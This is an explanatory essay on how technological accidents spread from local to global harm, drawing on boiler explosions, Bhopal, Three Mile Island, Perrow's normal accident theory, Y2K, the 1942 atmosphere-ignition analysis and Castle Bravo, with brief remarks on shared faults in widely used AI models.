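# Why accidents in complex technology can become global, and what that implies for AI

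## What makes an accident local or global

A technological accident is an unintended event in which something people made (a machine, a chemical, a program, a virus grown in a laboratory) harms people, their property or their surroundings. Most such accidents are local, with the serious harm staying near its source or inside one organisation, as when a boiler bursts and kills the people in the boiler house. A few are global, meaning that one cause does real harm on several continents. How far the harm has spread differs a good deal between accidents in steam power, chemistry, nuclear energy and software. The question of how far it could spread now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because people in nearly every country rely on a small number of AI models.

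An accident differs from an attack in that nobody intended the harm. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) reserves the word "accident" for harm that a small group foresaw as possible but did not want, such as the escape of a pathogen despite safety precautions. It uses "unseen risk" for harm that nobody anticipated. People ordinarily call both accidents, and this wider sense suits the history better because some of the harms that spread furthest surprised the people who caused them.

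### Reach, severity and reversibility

Reach is how many people and places one failure can affect. Severity is how badly the failure hurts those it affects. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, drew much the same distinction under the names "scope" and "intensity" and laid the two out as a grid. A fatal car crash has personal scope and terminal intensity. The thinning of the ozone layer has global scope, but Bostrom classed it as endurable, because humankind can recover from it or find ways to cope. (Bostrom's "global" covers the whole of humankind, a stricter test than harm on several continents.)

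Laboratory escapes show that a deadly accident can stay local while a milder one spreads worldwide. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported escapes between 1901 and 2024. In April 1979, someone at a Soviet military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. Most of the victims lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant. In 1977, an H1N1 influenza strain of a type that had vanished from humans in 1957 appeared in northeast China, then in the Soviet Union, and spread rapidly around the world. It caused mostly mild illness in people under 21.

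The 1977 virus was usually mild, but Dhawan and colleagues note that it caused excess deaths, largely among older people, and that estimates of the number vary widely. An accident that spreads very widely but does little harm in most cases can kill more people than a deadly one in a single town. A worldwide computer outage, however, can stop work on every continent and injure hardly anyone.

Accidents also differ in whether anyone can restore the earlier state of things, and how long that would take. Klinke and Renn, in their report *Prometheus unbound*, treat irreversibility as a separate criterion from the amount of damage, its geographic spread and its duration. Replanting a forest or cleaning a polluted water supply counts as restoration in their sense. They also list delay, the time between the event and its visible effects. Delay can extend an accident's reach, because a harm that stays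 hidden for years can spread for years before anyone tries to stop it. Whether an accident is reversible also depends on whose loss is considered. Bostrom's "endurable" means that the population recovers, although the deaths are permanent.

A global catastrophe is far more severe than most global accidents. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) defines it roughly as the death of a tenth or more of humanity, which today would mean over 800 million people. No technological accident has come close to that, so past accidents with worldwide effects are not precedents for a global catastrophe.

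### Why car crashes stay local

A technology can be used worldwide and still have local accidents, as cars do. The World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts road deaths in 2025 at 1.16 million, or roughly 3,200 a day, after the world had added more than a billion motor vehicles since 2011. These deaths are a global health problem, but they come from many separate crashes. Each crash involves a handful of vehicles on one stretch of road, and a driver who brakes too late in Lagos does not make a crash in Lima more likely.

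Renn's *White Paper on Risk Governance* classifies risks by where they originate and where they have effects. "Ubiquitous" risks occur in each country, while "trans-boundary" risks originate in one country and affect others. "International" risks originate in many countries at once and lead to global impacts. Renn's example is the carbon dioxide that causes climate change. A car belongs in two of these classes, because its crashes are a ubiquitous risk and its exhaust contributes to an international one.

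Car crashes are mostly, but not entirely, independent of each other. Ice or a holiday weekend causes more crashes across a whole region, and one car can start a pile-up. These effects weaken with distance. But if many manufacturers fitted the same defective part, or sent the same faulty software to their cars overnight, drivers on several continents could crash for the same reason.

An accident can also spread worldwide without involving a widely used technology. If the usual account of the 1977 influenza is right, the virus escaped from a single laboratory or vaccine trial. The evidence for that account is mainly genetic. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*, a 2024 review of such strains, describes the virus as almost identical to samples from 1950, as if it had been frozen in between. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*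 (2024) cautions that nobody has confirmed the escape. By contrast, *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant as local in scope, despite its size. How far harm spreads depends on what connects the site of the failure to the rest of the world.

### Five routes from a local failure to global harm

Avin and colleagues separate the thing that fails from the mechanism that spreads the failure. A regional crop failure, for instance, is far from a global catastrophe unless something spreads its effects. They sort these mechanisms into global natural processes, human-built networks, and replicators, which are things that copy themselves. For accidents, it helps to divide the mechanisms slightly differently, into five routes.

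Winds or currents can carry a substance across borders without human help once it enters a shared reservoir such as the atmosphere or the ocean. Dilution makes many releases harmless, so this route matters most for substances that last long enough to accumulate or that do damage at very low concentrations.

Other things, such as viruses and computer worms, copy themselves, so the size of the first release hardly matters. If every case leads to two more, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of copying alone.

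In a cascade, each failure causes further failures in the systems that depend on it. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the ship itself was a small problem, but the harm spread through the connections between ports, ships and buyers, and the stoppage cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

A shared fault is one defect that exists in many copies of a product. A common trigger, such as a date or an unusual input, can make all the copies fail without the failure spreading from one to another. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

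Finally, people can escalate a false signal. If a warning system reports an attack that is not happening, commanders might launch a real attack in response. The original fault may be trivial, since nearly all of the harm comes from the reaction.

These routes often combine. Avin and colleagues point out that a modern pandemic joins a replicator to the air-travel network, and a computer worm can do the same on a digital one. The routes also differ in how much time they leave for a response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort risks by how much damage exists before anyone can first react and how large the biggest single jump is after that. An epidemic grows through many moderate steps, which gives health authorities repeated chances to slow it. A nuclear war that begins with a false alarm grows through a few enormous steps, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call leverage. This leaves few chances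 to intervene, although blocking even one step would prevent a great deal of damage. A shared fault with a common trigger may leave no such chance, because the damage can reach full size at the start.

### The same average loss with a different worst day

A numerical example helps show the difference between independent failures and a shared fault. Suppose a million identical devices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, and technicians repair every failed device overnight.

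If the devices fail independently, an average of 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 fail each day. The standard deviation, which measures how much the daily number typically varies from that average, is the square root of 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 9,999/10,000, or almost exactly 10. On most days, therefore, between 90 and 110 devices fail.

Now suppose the same probability applies to a single fault that all the devices share. Nothing happens on 9,999 days out of 10,000, and on the remaining day all million devices fail together. The average wait for such a failure is 10,000 days, a little over 27 years.

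| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10,000 |
| An ordinary day | 90 to 110 failures | no failures |
| Chance of a first year with no failures | practically zero | 96% |
| Worst day | about 140 failures (in 27 years) | 1,000,000 failures |

The expected loss is the same in both cases. But the loss on the worst day under the shared fault is 10,000 times the loss on an average day under independent faults, and about 7,000 times the loss on the worst day the independent devices would normally have in 27 years.

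The chance of a first year without failures matters as much as the worst day, because a fleet with no failures on record looks safe even if it is the more dangerous one. Engineers who maintain the independent devices see about 36,500 failures a year and can study every one. Those who maintain the devices with the shared fault will probably see none in the first year, and have a 69% chance of seeing none in the first ten.

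Real devices fall between these extremes, and even a very small correlation moves them away from the safe one. For N devices with failure probability p, where every pair of devices has correlation ρ, the variance of the daily count is N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]. With a million devices and a correlation of only 1 in 10,000, the term in square brackets is about 101, and the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 100. An engineer could never detect a correlation that small by comparing two devices side by side. This is also why researchers measure how often different AI models make the same mistakes.

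Harm also depends on timing, so equal expected loss does not guarantee equal harm. A million failures on one day are usually worse than a million spread over 27 years. A repair service that handles 100 devices a day would need 10,000 days to fix a million, and someone whose telephone fails cannot borrow a neighbour's if that has failed too. But a brief fault that one remote correction fixes everywhere may do less harm than decades of separate failures that each need a repair.

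Sharing can also make each part safer, which is one reason people accept it. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, illustrate this with 100 ladders, each with a 1 in 10 chance of falling. If the ladders stand separately, the chance that all of them fall is 1 in 10^100, which is effectively zero. If they are tied together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but there is a real chance that all 100 fall at once. They conclude that dependence between parts can smooth out small disturbances while making total failure more likely.

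Dependence of this kind can also give losses a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare events account for much of the total. Human height doesn't have a heavy tail, and Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that no one on record has been more than twice as tall as the average. Some people, however, own more than a million times the average wealth. When losses are distributed like wealth, even a long run of ordinary years is a poor guide to how bad the worst year could be.

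### Complexity, coupling and systemic risk

Arnscheidt and colleagues call a jet engine complicated rather than complex because, despite its many parts, engineers can largely predict what it will do from its components. In accident research, the important kind of complexity is what the sociologist Charles Perrow called interactive complexity, in which a system's parts can affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Even a system of 50 switches, each either on or off, has about a thousand trillion possible states. No one can test them all, so a dangerous combination may first turn up in use.

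Two systems are tightly coupled when there is so little slack between them that a failure in one reaches the other before anyone can step in. A factory with a month's supply of parts can keep running if its supplier fails to deliver for a week, while a factory that receives parts on the morning it needs them stops the same day. Slack costs money and looks like waste in good years, so firms always have a reason to remove it.

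Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system of connected parts fails. If one bank collapses, its owners and some of its creditors lose money, but if the collapse frightens depositors into emptying the other banks, the whole banking system is in danger. A systemic failure is not necessarily global, since the system may end at a national border, as many power grids do. Complexity and tight coupling do not determine how far an accident's damage spreads either. A chemical plant can be very complex and tightly coupled and still do all its damage within a few kilometres, whereas a shared fault may be one wrong line in a fairly simple program that runs in every country.

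## Industrial accidents and the theory of complex systems, 1850s to 1999

### Steam boilers and learning by trial and error

Boiler explosions were among the most feared industrial accidents of the nineteenth century, but their damage was local. A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire heats water under pressure. If the metal gives way, the steam expands violently and much of the hot water turns to steam. British boilers of the eighteenth century rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded, as Bartrip explains in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. After 1800 engineers began using pressures above 30 pounds. Parliament's figures show 2 explosions between 1800 and 1809, 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, which killed 710 people. Part of the rise reflects better records and more boilers, but from about 1840 deaths grew faster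 than the horsepower of the engines.

Many owners didn't understand the boilers they had bought. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure, and a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Owners learned little from official inquiries, because a coroner's jury with no knowledge of engineering would usually return a verdict of accidental death. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that owners often took this as permission to carry on as before.

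In 1855 Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an association whose inspectors examined members' boilers and advised on repairs. It refused to insure the boilers because it thought insurance would make owners careless. But rival companies sold inspection and insurance together, and in 1864 the association had to offer a financial guarantee. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB) brought the combination to the United States in 1866. An insurer that also inspects loses money if it approves a bad boiler, so it has a reason to inspect properly. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* puts the cost of inspection at about half of premium income. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* reports that by 1920 HSB's inspectors had found almost 5.5 million defects and judged about 600,000 of them dangerous.

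It is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from inspection. In 1870 independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and the owners who paid for inspection may already have been the more careful ones. Yet deaths began to fall at about that time, while the number of boilers kept rising. Bartrip finds the fall hard to explain and lists possible causes besides inspection, including stronger steel, machine riveting, better medical care and an 1880 law that made employers liable for more of their workers' injuries.

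Boiler explosions in the United States kept increasing for longer. Hartford recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, according to *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in Scientific American in March 1881. Cook reports that by the early 1900s, 300 to 400 violent explosions were killing 400 to 500 people a year. On 20 March 1905, an old boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through the roof, and the collapse and fire killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier. Investigators blamed a hidden defect, which suggested that inspecting finished boilers was not enough and that rules for building them were also needed.

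Massachusetts adopted such rules within a few years, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) completed the first edition of its boiler code. Thomson (2013), in *Learning from Ignorance*, describes its contents as basic: the maximum allowable working pressure, the minimum distance between rows of rivets and the minimum capacity of relief valves. Some manufacturers fought the code. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a Philadelphia engineer, John C. Parker, accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. But most states and Canadian provinces eventually wrote the code into law. Thomson finds that the American explosion rate had fallen almost to zero by about 1970, although typical pressures had risen from 10 atmospheres to about 160 in modern power stations. Accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels still killed 127 people in North America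 over ten years, mostly in the 1990s, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*.

People also learned to prevent accidents without regulation. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated that boiler explosions on steamboats on America's western rivers fell from about 80 per billion person-miles travelled in 1825 to about 6 in 1851. The first federal law that they found to have had a clear effect passed in 1852. The number of explosions rose from 4 to 10 over the same period, because travel grew so much. They gave most of the credit for the lower rate to small changes by boatbuilders and engineers, such as a separate pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat stood at a dock. Science helped more slowly. In the 1830s researchers from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved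 a popular theory that water turned into explosive hydrogen inside them. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and confusion about the causes continued for years.

This was learning by trial and error, and it worked because society could survive each failure and because many more failures followed. After Brockton, engineers could study the wreckage, change the rules and see whether fewer boilers exploded over the next decade, but they learned this way only because people had died. The method would fail if an accident destroyed the people who were supposed to learn from it, and a later argument about global accidents starts from this point.

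### Why the damage stops at a distance

Thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe in the nineteenth century, and ASME describes the consequences as "locally focused". They were local partly because a boiler holds a limited amount of energy, which a blast wave spreads through a rapidly growing volume of air.

Hopkinson's law gives the relation. As Clancey (1982) states it, two explosions produce identical blast waves at distances proportional to the cube roots of their energies. The cube root appears because the volume of a sphere grows with the third power of its diameter, as Lee explains in *Air-Blast Characteristics*. If R is the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure and E is the energy of the explosion, then:

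R₂ / R₁ = (E₂ / E₁)^(1/3)

Eight times the energy therefore doubles the distance, and a thousand times the energy multiplies it by ten. Suppose an explosion can break windows 1 kilometre away. To break them 10,000 kilometres away, an explosion would need 10,000³ times the energy, or a trillion times as much. (The law assumes open air in every direction, so it would fail long before that point, but the sum gives an idea of the scale.)

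Debris and fire can reach places the blast is too weak to damage. Fitch mentions exploded boilers that travelled half a mile or more. Fire can spread as long as it has fuel, so a plant next to a forest or a crowded town is more dangerous than the same plant in a desert.

If a heavy, poisonous gas spreads along the ground in a layer of constant depth, the area it covers is proportional to the amount released, so four times as much gas doubles the radius. Wind can stretch the cloud much further in one direction. But the cloud also mixes with clean air as it moves, and no plant can release more gas than it holds or produces. If the gas neither copies itself nor stays dangerous at extreme dilution, people far enough away are safe.

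### Bhopal

The worst chemical plant accident in history, in Bhopal, India, stayed within these limits. It happened on the night of 2 to 3 December 1984 at a pesticide factory run by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. One tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid that boils at 39 °C and gives off heat when it reacts with water.

That evening a large quantity of water got into the tank, and how it got there is still disputed. Union Carbide maintains that an employee deliberately connected a hose, while many other investigators think that water from a pipe-cleaning job leaked through valves because workers had not fitted a metal disc to block the line. The water reacted with the tank's contents, and the heat this released sped up the reaction and raised the pressure. Workers noticed their eyes stinging at about 11.30 p.m. but took it for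 one of the plant's usual small leaks. Around an hour later the relief valve opened, and most of the tank's contents escaped over roughly two hours.

The plant had several safeguards against exactly this sequence, and none of them stopped it:

- Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit months earlier. The chemical was warmer than it should have been, and the tank's temperature alarm no longer gave a useful warning.
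- A scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby. It was also far too small for such a flow.
- A flare tower, which should have burned the gas, was out of service because workers had removed a corroded length of pipe.
- Water jets could not reach the top of the stack from which the gas came out.
- Operators did not transfer any of the liquid to the spare tank.

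The gas was heavier than air, and a light wind carried it over the poor settlements beside the factory while people slept. It covered about 40 square kilometres and exposed around half a million people. The first official death count was 2,259, and the state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 over the following twenty years. The later deaths are harder to count because many survivors died of lung disease and other illnesses that the gas is not alone in causing.

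By any of these counts, Bhopal killed far more people than most accidents that have spread worldwide. But the cloud thinned out within kilometres, and a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that handled the same chemical kept running normally that night.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

At Bhopal nearly every safeguard was broken, switched off or inadequate, so better maintenance and management might have prevented the disaster. Charles Perrow was more interested in accidents that could happen even in a plant where people were trying hard to be safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have such accidents because of how their parts fit together.

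Perrow sorted systems by their interactive complexity, from linear to complex, and their coupling, from loose to tight. In a linear system such as an assembly line, a breakdown at one station has obvious effects on the next. Loose coupling leaves operators time to pause and improvise.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
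| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms, mines |

Complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate, because nobody can write instructions for an unforeseen combination of faults. Operators of a tightly coupled system have no time to investigate and need to carry out drilled procedures immediately. A system in the top right of the table needs both at once, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, where the possible harm was greatest, and try to improve chemical plants and aircraft.

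His definition allows for stuck valves and human mistakes. A normal accident begins when two or more such failures, each of which the system could survive alone, combine in a way that operators can't understand in time. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short discussion by a computing research group, objects that complexity and coupling cannot produce an accident by themselves, since they are standing conditions and an accident needs an event to start it. This is right, but it weakens the theory little. Small failures happen constantly in any large plant, and Perrow's claim is about how the system's structure lets them combine into accidents.

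### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In a reactor of this type, one circuit of water carries heat from the radioactive core. Water in a second circuit absorbs that heat and turns to steam, which drives a turbine. At about 4 a.m. workers were clearing a blockage in a filter on the second circuit. Water apparently leaked into an air line that controlled valves, the valves shut, and the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped.

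Backup pumps started within seconds, as designed. But maintenance staff had left two valves closed after a test two days earlier, so no water got through. In Perrow's account, a paper tag on the control panel covered one of the lights that would have shown the valves were closed. With no water to remove its heat, the first circuit grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to release some pressure, and the reactor shut itself down. The core still needed cooling because radioactive material keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops.

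The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the panel indicated that it was shut, because the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close. Water poured out of the first circuit for more than two hours.

Emergency pumps began to replace the water automatically. But steam was forming around the core and pushing water up into a tank connected to the reactor, so the tank's gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators were watching that gauge. Their training had taught them to fear overfilling the circuit, which could burst pipes, so they cut the emergency flow back. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell far behind. About half of the core melted before the operators regained control.

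Each failure in this chain was ordinary. Relief valves had stuck before, and at every large plant someone occasionally leaves a valve in the wrong position. Perrow argued that blaming the operators relied on hindsight, since they had acted sensibly on what their instruments showed. The accident did little harm outside the plant because a thick concrete building held in nearly all of the radioactive material. People living nearby received a lower average dose than they would from a chest X-ray.

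Three Mile Island also illustrates Perrow's claim that safety devices can cause accidents, since the relief valve was there to protect the reactor. The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit is a clearer example. Its builders added metal plates inside the vessel as a precaution against a meltdown, and in 1966 one came loose, blocked coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. Each added device is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. It can also hide a fault by compensating for it, or lead managers to run the plant harder.

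Backups can still be worth having, but they may protect less than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose two pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that something disables both, such as a technician leaving both valves shut. The chance of losing both rises to about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the shared cause. A third pump behind the same valves would barely reduce that chance.

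### High-reliability organisations and Sagan's comparison

Perrow's theory does not easily explain why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. By Perrow's reasoning, a carrier should have frequent disasters, because it launches and lands jets on a short, crowded, moving deck beside fuel and bombs, with a crew that is mostly young and constantly changing.

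The researchers found that orders on a carrier followed rank in quiet periods, but during flight operations decisions went to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, and several people watched each critical step and listened to the same radio channels. The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with the group, told of a seaman who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. Commanders diverted the aircraft in the air, and the next day they held a ceremony to praise him. Weick argued that disasters are too harmful to be such organisations' main way of learning, so they learn from small errors, simulations and stories.

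This is evidence that an organisation can combine central discipline with local judgement, which Perrow had thought almost impossible. It is weaker evidence that other organisations can do the same. The researchers set out to explain organisations that already had good records, so they could not see whether others with the same habits had failed. A navy can also pay for constant training and spare staff, while a company under pressure to produce may not want to. The American nuclear industry did try after 1979, by having plant operators inspect each other.

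Scott Sagan, a political scientist, set the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). His test was the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This looked like a favourable case for the high-reliability school, since there had been no accidental nuclear war and the organisations had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. He compared what each theory predicted:

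| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders' priorities** | Safety can come first | Safety competes with other goals |
| **Backups** | Make a system safer | Can add hidden interactions |
| **Discipline and training** | Produce reliable local decisions | Cannot prepare people for unimagined faults |
| **Learning** | People correct errors after each incident | Blame and secrecy distort the lessons |

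Sagan went through military records and found a long series of dangerous incidents, some of which involved safety systems. He also found that officers had sometimes covered up mistakes or drawn reassuring lessons from them. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than he had expected.

But a near miss can support either theory, because Perrow's followers see it as an accident that almost happened and his opponents see it as a safeguard that worked. La Porte replied to Sagan in 1994 that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often accidents happen and how far effort can reduce them, which neither theory quantifies.

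This exposes the main weakness of Perrow's work. He placed systems in his table by judgement, with no scale for measuring complexity or coupling. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of the book for people who work on patient safety, treats hospitals as tightly coupled, which seems right for an operating theatre but wrong for a clinic where patients can come back next week. People who know that a system has had a bad accident may also be more inclined to call it complex. The claim that accidents will happen "sooner or later" is also very hard to refute. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate above 1 in 100 reactor-years, the chance of 300 reactor-years without one is below e^(−3), or about 5%. Such a run would make a rate that high unlikely, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still be entirely possible. Perrow's account of how accidents unfold is therefore more convincing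 than his prediction that particular industries must have them.

### The test of Y2K

In 1999, Perrow made a more testable suggestion in a postscript to a new edition of *Normal Accidents*, about the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored a year as two digits, so 2000 would look the same as 1900, and a program might calculate a negative age or reject a valid payment. Perrow wrote that Y2K could be "the quintessential Normal Accident". He expected small date errors to interact in ways nobody could imagine, and feared that closely linked systems would turn them into a cascade. He also criticised the American power industry for declaring itself ready.

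The power stayed on on 1 January 2000, and none of the faults that occurred set off the chain of failures Perrow had feared. The Pentagon lost some spy-satellite data for several hours, and some monitoring equipment at Japanese nuclear plants failed without affecting safety. One of the more serious errors came to light months later in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer had miscalculated mothers' ages and given about 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

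One explanation is that people fixed the Y2K bug in time. The US Department of Commerce estimated American spending on it at about $100 billion. When programmers set the clocks on test systems forward, they found faults in banking, payroll and industrial software, some of which would have stopped important work. Programmers also knew the deadline years ahead, an advantage the operators at Three Mile Island did not have.

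Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States, yet had few serious failures. Many small firms and schools that did little to prepare also had few. Some relied less on old software or received the corrected products that suppliers sent to all their customers, and others repaired programs as they broke. Still, if small date errors had been as likely to cascade as Perrow feared, the least prepared countries should have had many more serious failures in January.

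Most plausibly, repair prevented many individual failures, particularly in large and old systems, and forecasts of general collapse were exaggerated. Nobody can separate the two effects precisely, because no country left all its software unrepaired. Y2K was also an odd example of a normal accident, because its central danger was a shared fault with a single trigger, which could have done harm on every continent even if each affected program had been simple and had failed alone.

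Perrow's theory explains how an accident starts and grows inside a system, and he treated the harm outside as a separate matter. He judged a technology's potential for catastrophe by its possible victims, from its own workers to bystanders and generations not yet born. After Bhopal he used the term "Union Carbide factor" for the idea that a plant accident becomes a catastrophe only when many outside circumstances coincide, such as the wind, the hour and the number of people living nearby. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl belong in the same corner of his table, but the Pennsylvania reactor stood inside a sealed concrete building. The Soviet reactor had no such building, and in 1986 the wind carried its radioactive material across Europe.

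## Nuclear accidents and false alarms, 1942 to 2011

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, physicists meeting in Berkeley, California, to plan an atomic bomb asked whether it might set the whole atmosphere on fire. Their work is the first known attempt to calculate whether an engineering test could destroy the world.

Before the first atomic bomb was built, the physicist Edward Teller worried that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, or join together. Fusion would release more heat, which might fuse the nitrogen in the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train from Berkeley to discuss the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who would head the laboratory's theory division,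 estimated that the chance of this happening was very low, and the first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a secret report for Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. They therefore compared the two rates at each temperature:

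safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out. For energy production, they used the reaction they feared most, in which two nitrogen nuclei form magnesium and helium:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

(An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy used for single particles.) The energy loss occurs because fast nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays when other nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent enough to these X-rays that most of their energy escapes without heating the next layer of air.

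Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made pessimistic assumptions. In their worst case, any two nuclei that touched would react, and all 17.7 MeV released would stay in the air as heat. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The margin narrowed as the air grew hotter, and at about 10 MeV, or over 100 billion degrees, losses were less than three times the gains. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that the air around a bomb reaches only a few million degrees.

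The size of the region a bomb would have to heat gave a second margin of safety. The particles released by fusion travel tens of metres through air before they stop, so a small hot region would lose them and cool. The three physicists calculated that a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would, by their figures, take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

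Despite these numbers, they allowed for a "distant" possibility that the burning could spread in some way they had not modelled, and called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

Later work supported the report's conclusion. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain. The largest bomb ever exploded was about 50 megatons.

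*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) points out that nobody could derive a probability of ignition from the 1946 analysis, which gave a safety factor. People have often treated the question as if somebody had calculated one. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the bomb if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably invented the number and that it was far too large. Taken at face value, it would also have been a strange threshold, because with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives.

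If the physics in the report is right, the chance of ignition is practically zero. Nearly all the risk worth worrying about was therefore that the physics was wrong, for example because the physicists had overlooked a reaction.

### Castle Bravo

Weapon designers at Los Alamos did overlook an important reaction a few years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons (the energy of 15 million tons of TNT), while the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* gives the expected yield as 6 megatons.

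The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. About 40% was lithium-6, which turns into helium and tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers had treated as almost inert. In the usual account, the very fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and left a neutron free to cause further reactions. More than half of the lithium therefore acted as fuel that the designers had not counted. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of potentially catastrophic physics experiments, reports that the same error affected Castle Romeo, another bomb in the series, which yielded 11 megatons, triple the forecast.

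Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited atolls downwind and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill and one died. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, according to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by an American defence agency.

Kunkle and Ristvet, however, dispute part of the familiar story. Eleven days before the test, the designers sent its scientific leaders an upper limit of 15 megatons. They did not expect a yield that high but wanted safety planners to allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used an even higher limit to set the safe distances for aircraft. Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that a bomb of the expected size would still have contaminated the islands, because a 7-megaton bomb later in the series produced a cloud almost as large. On this evidence, the experts' best estimate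 was badly wrong but the yield stayed within their upper limit, and the islanders suffered mainly because of poor planning for fallout.

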